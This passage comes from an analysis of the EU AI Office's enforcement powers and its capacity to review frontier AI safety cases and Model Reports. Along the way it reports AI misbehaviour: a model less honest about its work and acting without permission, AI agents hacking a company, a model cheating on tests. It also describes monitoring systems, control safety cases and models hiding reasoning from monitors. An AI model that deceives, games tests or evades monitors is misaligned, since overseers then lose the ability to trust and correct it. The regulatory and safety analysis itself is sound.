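# The EU AI Office's technical capacity to assess AI safety cases, and how it could grow

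## The AI Office, the rules it enforces and its powers

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises the companies behind the most capable AI models. Its authority comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to make those companies hand over documents, open their models to testing and change their practices, and it can fine those that refuse. Many of the documents it can demand work like a safety case, a term from fields such as nuclear power and aviation for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The Office's staff have to judge whether such arguments are sound.

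The Act covers both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. AI systems are finished products, such as software that ranks job applicants. General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build products on them. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that national authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, with support from Brussels, while the Commission alone enforces the rules on models. If the Office misses a problem with a model under those rules, there is no second regulator to catch it.

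### Which models, and what their developers owe

The heaviest duties fall on developers ("providers" in the Act) of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause society-wide harm, for instance to democratic processes or to public and economic security. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, the rules apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

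*Article 51*, in the European Commission's official consolidated text of the Act, sets out two routes into the category. The first is for models with "high impact capabilities", which technical tools such as benchmarks are supposed to establish. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). The second is a decision by the Commission that a model below that threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact. In making this decision, the Commission can consider test results, the number of users, how far the model scales and what tools it can operate. It can also change the computation threshold by secondary legislation as training methods improve.

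Article 52, reproduced in *CHAPTER V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires developers to report a model within two weeks of when it meets the capability condition or when they learn that it will. The Commission can also designate an unreported model as posing systemic risk. A developer may accept that its model meets the criteria but argue, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes, that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing systemic risks. The Office must accept or reject this technical argument before any question about safety measures arises.

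The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the basic duties of every developer of a general-purpose model. Developers must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's limits. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model has systemic risk. Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

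Article 55 sets out the safety duties themselves. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the data-law publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer must evaluate its model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. The Act sets no numerical threshold for these duties, such as a maximum probability of a catastrophe or a pass mark on a test, so a developer cannot show compliance by measurement alone and has to argue that what it did was enough.

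### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice fills in some of what the Act leaves open. Independent experts drafted it with input from more than a thousand interested parties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory agrees, among other things, to send the Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable.

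Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory. Under Article 53, a developer may rely on an approved code to show compliance until a harmonised European standard exists; one that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an analysis by a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed. Christoph adds that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and tells other developers to expect more numerous and more detailed requests for information.

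The guidelines rightly present this as an incentive to sign, but it also makes more work for the Office. Signatories' documents share a structure, so a reviewer can learn what to look for and compare developers. A company that hasn't signed the Code can use its own method, and the Office then has to judge whether that method is sound before assessing the results. The developers that need the closest scrutiny are therefore also likely to take the most expert time per model.

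### Where the Office sits

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and is not an independent agency. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission. The Commission therefore holds the legal power to demand information, order measures and impose fines, while the Office does the work that supports those decisions.

On the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, in a version from May 2026, the Office has six units and two advisers, one a lead scientific adviser and the other for international affairs. The units are:

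- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

The AI Safety unit (A3 in the Commission's numbering) oversees the models with systemic risk. Most of the other units exist at least partly to promote AI in Europe. So although the Office has more than 125 staff, far fewer are available to read safety documents.

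The Office's remit may also widen. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal the Office would supervise AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. Christoph already considered the Office badly under-resourced for its mandate and counted this as a further strain.

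### The powers in order

The Act gives the Commission four main instruments. Their preconditions differ, and secondary accounts tend to blur them.

| Step | What the text requires first |
|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | No finding of any kind; a dialogue with the developer is optional |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Consultation of the AI Board, and either a gap in the information from Article 91 or a systemic risk to investigate |
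| Request to mitigate a systemic risk (Article 93) | An Article 92 evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Only that the step be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine (Article 101) | A finding of an intentional or negligent breach, after preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

**Information.** *Article 91* lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documentation it already had to draw up, or for any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect anything. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, mention the possible fines and specify what information the Commission wants, so the reviewer has to know what to ask for. A reviewer who does not know that a test score can depend heavily on how many attempts the model had will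 not think to ask for that number, and the developer can comply without providing it.

**Evaluation.** The Act lets the Office have a model tested on two grounds. The first is that the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance. The second, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, is to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who advise the Office. Christoph describes this ground as the alert itself, but the wording also allows the Office to start on its own initiative. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative, but it does not need the Board's consent.

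The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the Panel to issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The Panel's procedural rules, reproduced online in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), also require at least a simple majority of members to agree, which means 31 people on a panel of 60. Even then, the Commission "may" use its powers but does not have to, and none of the steps in the table requires an alert. An alert does put a reasoned warning from outside experts on the file, which the Office would find awkward to ignore.

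Article 92 mentions access through an API (the interface through which outside software sends a model requests) and access to source code. Two years later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the details and went much further. Access may extend to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may inspect and modify the system's internal state while they interact with it. They may receive every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging, so that the developer cannot see which tests the evaluators run.

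On paper, this is about as much access as an outside examiner could ask for, but studying a model through its weights takes computing power, secure facilities and people who have done that kind of work before. Partly for that reason, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate on its behalf, either directly from the Scientific Panel or through an open call or procurement. It has to consider an expert's ties to the industry, including any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer under examination may object to the choice.

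**Measures.** The Commission can then request changes, and a developer that ignores a request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure. The first lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representation, but omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To have a developer mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission must use the second kind, which requires an evaluation under Article 92 that has given rise to serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can still fine a company for breaching Article 55 without having evaluated the model.

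The third kind, restricting a model's availability or taking it off the market, has no such explicit condition. A withdrawal without solid technical evidence would still be unlikely to survive a court challenge, because EU measures must be proportionate.

During a structured dialogue, a developer may also offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct. The comparison is fair, though a promise to sell off a subsidiary is easier to check than a promise that a new filter will stop a model from helping with a biological weapon. The Commission's implementing regulation allows it to reopen proceedings if the commitments prove ineffective, but this depends on someone detecting the failure.

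**Fines.** The European Commission's *Article 101*, which reflects the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives a single maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum applies equally to breaking the rules, withholding or falsifying information, ignoring a requested measure and denying access to a model. The 3% exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, and Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph gives the same maximum for breaches in general but a lower one, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. That lower tier does not appear in *Article 101*.

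If the maximum fine for refusal were lower, a company with damaging test results could find it cheaper to withhold them than to disclose them and face the consequences. The single ceiling removes that incentive, at least as far as the maximum fine is concerned. When setting the actual fine, the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and take into account commitments made under the Code.

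A fine also takes time. The Commission has to send its preliminary findings to the developer, which gets at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In a case about whether a safety argument was adequate, judges who are not technical experts would therefore have to weigh the Office's technical reasoning against that of the company that built the model.

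### Supervision, not licensing

These articles do not require a developer to obtain the Office's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Even for the most capable models, the developer makes its own assessment, documents it and decides when to release the model. By contrast, the Act requires an outside body to assess certain high-risk AI systems before they enter the market.

This choice is defensible. A licensing office with too few experts would either delay every release or approve models without proper scrutiny, and such approval might do more harm than no approval at all. Supervision lets a small staff concentrate on the cases that worry them. The drawback is that the Office has to take the initiative, and a model may have been in use for months before anyone there has formed a view of its safety documents. A recall would achieve little if the developer had already published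 the model's weights.

The rule that release comes first has one exception. The European Commission's implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks right on first examination. This power is for emergencies, and developers do not routinely need approval before release. It may also be open to legal challenge, since Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 contain no such interim power and an implementing act is supposed to carry out a law, not add to it. The power would also be hard to use, because staff would have to judge a model they may barely have seen, within days, against the developer's own account.

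### The timetable

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since developers tend to replace their leading models within months, this grace period mostly applies to models that are no longer the most capable. The Omnibus, which the EU adopted in the summer of 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but, as WSGR Data Advisor points out, did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement. The implementing regulation with the detailed rules on access took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

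During the year in between, the Office collected information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues". It has described these as its preferred first tool, to be continued and perhaps intensified now that it has formal powers to fall back on. In May 2026, Christoph warned that relying on the dialogues was risky. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. He credits this with making other platforms take their duties seriously, even though none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He argued that if the AI Office's dialogues yield only vague assurances, developers will conclude that they need not take their duties seriously.

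He may be right about deterrence. But the choice between dialogue and formal proceedings matters less if the Office cannot follow the technical argument, because either way the developer knows far more about its model and has a strong incentive to present it favourably. A company can answer every request on time and in full and still leave the Office with several hundred pages of test results and reasoning that nobody there can fault or vouch for. The Act gives the Office the legal power to demand a safety argument, but whether the Office has, or could acquire, the ability to judge one is a harder question.

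## What a safety case is, and what developers must give the AI Office

A safety case sets out a developer's reasoning so that somebody else can check it. It has four parts. The claim is what the developer wants the reader to accept, for instance that selling access to a model does not significantly raise the risk of major cyberattacks. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support directly. The evidence can include test results, training records and expert judgement. The context states the conditions under which the claim should hold, such as the model's version, users, tools and safeguards. If the developer later gives the model web access that it lacked during testing, the case may fail even if every test result is correct.

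Developers also produce documents that look similar to safety cases. A test report might record that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises, but a reader cannot tell from this whether 12 is reassuring. A checklist records that the developer ran its tests and hired outside testers, but a developer can do both and still release a dangerous model. A company safety policy sets general rules, often for models the company has not yet built. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, these policies specify when a company will test its models and under what conditions it will halt development or deployment.

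Under the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. The policy sets this requirement, but someone still has to make a safety case that a given model's safeguards meet it.

The method comes from British industrial regulation. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, Britain introduced licensing for commercial reactors, and operators came to justify the safety of their plants to the inspectorate in writing. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case, and 1992 regulations made this compulsory. The reasoning was that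 an operator knows its own plant best and so should have to show that the plant is safe. The regulator also had to accept the safety case before an offshore operator could operate, whereas a developer can release a model in the EU without such acceptance.

Buhl and colleagues brought the idea to advanced AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) and argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. They use "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", which makes their definition very close to the Code of Practice's requirement that developers justify why a model's systemic risks are "acceptable".

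### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues set out the usual classification in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. (They add a fourth kind, in which people defer to the judgement of AI advisers that have proved reliable. It is of little use to a regulator for now.)

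In an **inability** argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even if someone tried hard to make it. If true, this holds even after a user has bypassed the model's refusals or a thief has stolen the model. But the developer has to prove a negative, and prove it again for each more capable model.

**Safeguards.** The developer concedes that the model could cause the harm but argues that safeguards would prevent it. Safeguards against misuse by people might include filters on user requests or checks on who gets access. Safeguards against misbehaviour by the model might include a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and monitoring of everything the model does.

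*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) inside a company that might leak confidential data. Testers build a version of the model that tries to leak data, and the developer measures how often the safeguards catch it. The developer must then show that the testers drew out the model's full capabilities, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

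**Trustworthiness.** In this kind of argument, the developer accepts that the model has the ability and the opportunity to do harm, but argues that it will not. The evidence comes from tests of the model's behaviour and from how the developer trained it. This evidence is the hardest to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

It can still count against a model. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission.

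Real safety cases combine these arguments, and the mix depends on the setting. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's behaviour. Once a model has wider access to the world, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software.

### A worked example: can the model help with a cyberattack?

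*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) gives developers a template for arguing that a new model cannot meaningfully help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. The argument runs from threats to test tasks to results. The example below follows that order, but its details and numbers are invented.

The top claim is that releasing the model through an API, with web search and a tool for running code, does not significantly increase the likelihood or severity of major cyberattacks. The developer has to support this claim in four steps.

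**1. Threat models.** The developer describes how the model could lead to serious harm. For example, a beginner might use it to attack a hospital with ransomware, a skilled gang might use it to find unknown software flaws faster, or the model might move through a company's network with little human direction. The developer then claims that the list covers every route that matters. Records of past attacks and interviews with security experts can support this claim, but nobody can prove that the list is complete.

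**2. Proxy tasks.** The developer cannot test a real attack on a hospital, so it chooses tasks that stand in for the difficult parts of one, such as breaking into a simulated network. The developer claims that any model able to help with the real attack would also succeed at these tasks. If that is right, a model that fails them cannot help with the attack.

The reasoning only works if the proxy is no harder than the real task. If it is harder, a model might fail it and still be useful to a criminal. A model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because the proxy may be easier than the real task.

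**3. Test conditions.** The next claim is that the tests brought out the most the model can do. This is called elicitation, and it includes giving the model good tools, removing its tendency to refuse and allowing it enough attempts. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. If a developer reports only the 10%, the figure is accurate but understates how likely such an attacker is to succeed.

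**4. Results.** Suppose the model solves most of the beginner tasks, a few intermediate ones and none of the 20 expert tasks. Even if the tasks are a fair sample, zero out of 20 is statistically compatible (at the usual 95% confidence level) with a true success rate of up to about 14%, so the developer needs a safety margin. The developer also has to state when the conclusion lapses, for example once it gives the model better tools.

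The top claim is only as strong as the weakest of these steps. The weakest is often the second, which rests mostly on expert judgement, and a reader who goes straight to the table of results will miss it.

### Why developers are moving from inability to safeguards

In 2024, a developer of a leading model could plausibly make this argument. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI could no longer rely on it for its newest model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety policy, the level at which a model could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm. There was also evidence from outside the laboratory, because a month earlier OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

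When a model starts to pass the proxy tasks, the developer can write harder ones, as long as they are no harder than a real attack. Eventually the developer can't make the tasks any harder within that limit. It then has to concede that the model has the capability and base its safety argument on safeguards instead.

OpenAI's response in August shows what such an argument has to cover. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for successful actions) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also isolated untrusted code more tightly and monitored more of its models' activity.

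OpenAI's monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small unit of text. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

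These are serious measures, but each needs its own supporting argument. The argument for the classifiers should cover how often they miss something and whether a model could learn to avoid them. The two half-hours allow up to an hour between a concern and a pause, which is adequate only if the model cannot do irreversible damage in that time. To show that, the developer has to return to arguments about what the model can do.

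The inability argument is still useful for less capable models and for harms that even the best models cannot yet cause. But for the models that most concern the AI Office, developers will increasingly rely on arguments about their own infrastructure and staff, which a reviewer cannot check by running the model through a public API.

### What a Model Report must contain

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires two documents from developers. The first, the Safety and Security Framework, is a company safety policy that sets out how the developer will decide whether risks are acceptable and what safeguards it will need as its models improve. In the second, the Model Report, the developer applies that policy to a particular model. The chapter never uses the term "safety case", but the Model Report comes much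 closer to one than the Framework does.

Under the Code, a Model Report has to include:

- **A description of the model.** This covers its design, training, capabilities and expected use, the versions on offer, and how the developer intends it to behave, including the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.
- **Reasons for proceeding.** The developer must give a "detailed justification" for why the systemic risks are acceptable, with its safety margins. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead.
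- **Risk analysis and test results.** The developer must provide its estimates of each risk and all test results relevant to understanding them. It must explain how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's capabilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of humans.
- **Safeguards and security.** The report must describe every safety measure and its limitations, and explain how the developer protects the model against theft.
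- **Outside reports.** The developer must include any available reports from independent testers and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If no independent tester took part, it must justify that.
- **What comes next.** The report must outline how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months, and anything about it that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique.

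The analysis must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also look for other risks.

This is a demanding list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter set a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". For each relevant test, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. This is especially useful because a reader can see whether the model failed a task or refused to try, but five samples is very few. If a model refused in 5% of runs, five random samples would include no refusals about 77% of the time. The Office can ask for more, and probably should whenever a safety case depends on a test result.

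The Code also provides for independent testing of the model before release. A developer may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### When it is due, and what the developer may leave out

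Developers must give the Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. The Code does not require earlier access, so the Office may first see the justification on the day the public gets the model.

The Code also lets a developer delay the full report by up to 15 business days, or three weeks, if the Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must still send an interim report without delay, but it only has to contain the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape, not the test results. The Office might therefore have the developer's argument for up to three weeks after a release without the evidence needed to check it.

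A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined. Such grounds include a serious incident, a significant change in the model's capabilities, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the developer's own change to the model makes the update necessary, the developer must complete the update before releasing that change. Even without such grounds, it must send an update for its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a more capable model is due for release in less than a month.

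*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act tacitly assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that this assumption fails for agents that act on their own and adapt. The Code's rules partly answer this criticism, because new tools and new uses can both trigger an update. But they depend on the developer to notice the change, including changes in what other companies have built on its model.

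The developer must send the Office the report without redactions, except where national security laws require them. It cannot redact for commercial confidentiality, because the Office is itself bound to protect what it receives. The national security exception could still leave gaps where the Office most needs evidence. Most leading developers are American, and American law is most likely to restrict their most sensitive results, such as those on nuclear weapons.

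The public gets much less than the AI Office. The Code requires developers to publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, after removing sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes this duty as a significant improvement on current practice, but treats it as a firm requirement. Outside experts who want to help the Office find flaws will often have only the summary to work from.

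### What counts as acceptable

A safety case must show that a model meets a standard, and the Code lets the developer set most of that standard. For each of the four named risks, the Code requires the developer to define measurable "risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. A developer might define one tier as "can help a beginner with a known attack" and the next as "can break into a well-defended network unaided". The developer must then explain how using these tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin to allow for weak testing, future improvements and safeguards that fail.

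AI Frontiers argues that fixing the tiers beforehand helps because a company must then decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before it has a finished product to sell. This does constrain the company, but the company also writes the tiers and can revise them, as long as it records how and why. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum probability of harm. A developer must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but the estimate may be a single word such as "moderate".

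A numerical risk limit in the law would be falsely precise, because nobody can yet calculate the probability that a model will contribute to a biological attack. Without one, the Office has to judge both whether the model meets the developer's standard and whether that standard is good enough, since a developer with lax risk tiers could write a flawless argument that its model satisfies them.

The Code also allows an argument by comparison. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model if the new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks, creates no materially different way for the harm to occur, and has no known features that would materially raise the risk. This can exempt the developer from independent testing before release and from publishing a summary.

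The idea is sensible, since repeating months of work for a smaller version of an existing model would achieve little. The weakness is in which models can serve as the reference. A model released after the Code can qualify once its developer has completed the full risk process, found the risks acceptable and sent in the Model Report, provided that there are no other reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. The Office must have received the report but need not have read it or agreed with it. If the first report contains a mistake that nobody catches, the developer can carry it over to every later model that it compares with the first.

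### How close a Model Report comes to a safety case

| Part of a safety case | What a Model Report contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model's systemic risks are acceptable | A standard of acceptability from anyone but the developer |
| Argument | A "detailed justification", with safety margins | A required structure that ties each claim to its evidence |
| Evidence | All relevant test results, samples of outputs, outside reports | A guarantee that it arrives by the day of release |
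| Context | Model versions, expected use, assumptions about how others will use the model | Certainty about what other companies will build |
| Limits | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail | A duty to argue the strongest case against release |
| Independent review | Findings of outsiders who tested the model | An outsider's view of the argument as a whole |

The missing structure will probably cause the Office the most work. A developer could comply by submitting ten pages of justification and several hundred pages of test results, without showing which result supports which claim. The reviewer would have to reconstruct the argument before checking it, and might produce a better one than the developer had.

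The drafters may have been right not to prescribe a format. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for advanced AI as nascent, and a rigid template from 2025 would have suited inability arguments just as developers were about to stop relying on them. The Office could still tell developers what it finds easy to review, and they would have reason to listen. Even a perfect report would not settle whether a developer complies with the Act, because under the Code's own terms, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

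### What developers publish on their own

OpenAI has come closest to adopting the term. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises the guidelines, which rest on alignment training (teaching a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. Alignment training supports an argument from trustworthiness, while containment and monitoring support an argument from safeguards. None supports an argument from inability, which suggests that OpenAI no longer expects to rely on one during training.

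Most of the advice is practical. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its training tasks. They should also track how often it recognises that it is being tested, and stop work if the rate passes a set limit. The software that scores a model should not have access to its step-by-step reasoning, because a model scored on its reasoning might learn to hide its thinking from the monitors. Developers should also use models from the current training run to attack their own sandboxes, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.

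These are good practices, but a list of them is closer to a checklist than to a safety case, which must also argue that they are sufficient for a particular model. OpenAI more or less concedes this. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warns that the complexity that emerges with each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the proposals would be enough, but thought they would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current position if OpenAI fully implemented them.

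By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had already introduced. It said in the same statement that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. OpenAI therefore has people whose job is to question the argument, but the company or its parent foundation appoints them.

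Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Risk Report, which became part of its safety policy in February 2026 and gives the company's own assessment of the risks from its models. This is closer to the purpose of a safety case than a list of practices is. Anthropic has also undertaken to describe in these reports how it checks a representative sample of its training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude models should behave. The checks aim to catch egregious inconsistencies "in ways that Claude itself can detect". Using a model to check training material on this scale is reasonable, since people could never read it all. But if Anthropic then cites the results as a reason to trust Claude, part of its evidence comes from the model whose trustworthiness is in question. A reviewer would want to know how often Claude misses a problem that a human would spot.

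The difference in timing may matter more to the Office than the difference in style. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, whereas a Model Report is due when a model reaches the market. In May 2026, OpenAI also announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for European and Californian law. The framework applies to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk is that they get around human oversight.

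A model that breaks out of its sandbox during training could therefore do damage well before its Model Report is due. Under the Code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach to the Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, but by then the harm has happened. If OpenAI is now writing safety cases for its training runs, the Office has good reason to ask for them under Article 91, because the duty to manage risk under the Code begins during development.

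## What it takes to assess a safety case

An assessor can read a safety case in an afternoon or spend months looking for flaws in it. Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice defines levels of depth for a review, but it is useful to distinguish four. In a completeness check, the assessor confirms that the developer has supplied everything the rules require. In a desk review, the assessor tests the reasoning, using the documents and the developer's answers to questions. In a re-analysis, the assessor analyses the developer's raw test records again, and in independent re-testing, the assessor runs new tests on the model. The ordering is informal, and a real review often mixes the levels.

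### Four levels of review

| Level | People | Access and computing | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | An official with a list of requirements | The documents and an ordinary computer | Missing sections, missing results, no stated safety margin | Anything wrong with what the developer did supply |
| Desk review | Safety engineers, machine-learning specialists, experts in the harm concerned | The documents, related publications and the developer's answers; an ordinary computer | Vague claims, missing threats, faulty inferences, documents that contradict each other | False data and results the developer left out |
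| Re-analysis of the developer's data | Statisticians and people who have run such tests | Full test records and scoring software; secure storage and moderate computing power | Scoring mistakes, broken test runs, wrong statistics | Whatever the developer's tests could not have shown |
| Independent re-testing | Engineers who build tests, specialists in elicitation, experts in the harm | The model, sometimes without its safeguards or with its weights; substantial computing power | Weak elicitation, results that nobody can reproduce, behaviour the developer did not look for | Threats that nobody thought to test |

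Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 30 runs of a hacking exercise, but in 12 of them the simulated network had crashed before the model could do anything. An official running a completeness check would confirm that the result was reported and look no further. A desk reviewer might ask how the developer checked its test network, but would learn only what the developer knows. Someone reading the run records would quickly notice the crashes. A re-tester would avoid the fault, but might need weeks to build another network.

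METR's reviews of several Anthropic risk reports show how much a careful reader can find without examining the underlying data. In one report, Anthropic cited a staff survey in which 0 of 16 participants believed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could be made into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compared this figure with the technical document Anthropic had published alongside the model. Three of the 16 had at first thought such a replacement likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR rated the report's wording a minor issue, but it worried that the follow-up had pressured those five, and it did not think such a small survey would reliably catch a worrying new capability.

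Questions can also turn up facts that the developer did not know. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for instance that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant capability. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

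Even so, desk reviewers depend on what the developer tells them. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model. It also wanted to check for misrepresentations by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

During the 2026 review, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems. The error had probably made the model look more capable of sabotage than it was, so correcting it helped Anthropic's argument. But it also left METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments, and a reviewer would have to re-analyse the data to find them. In its own tests, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, which were not in Anthropic's report. It found five for the model's predecessor,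 but cautions that the comparison is rough because it used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models.

### Is it the right claim, and are any threats missing?

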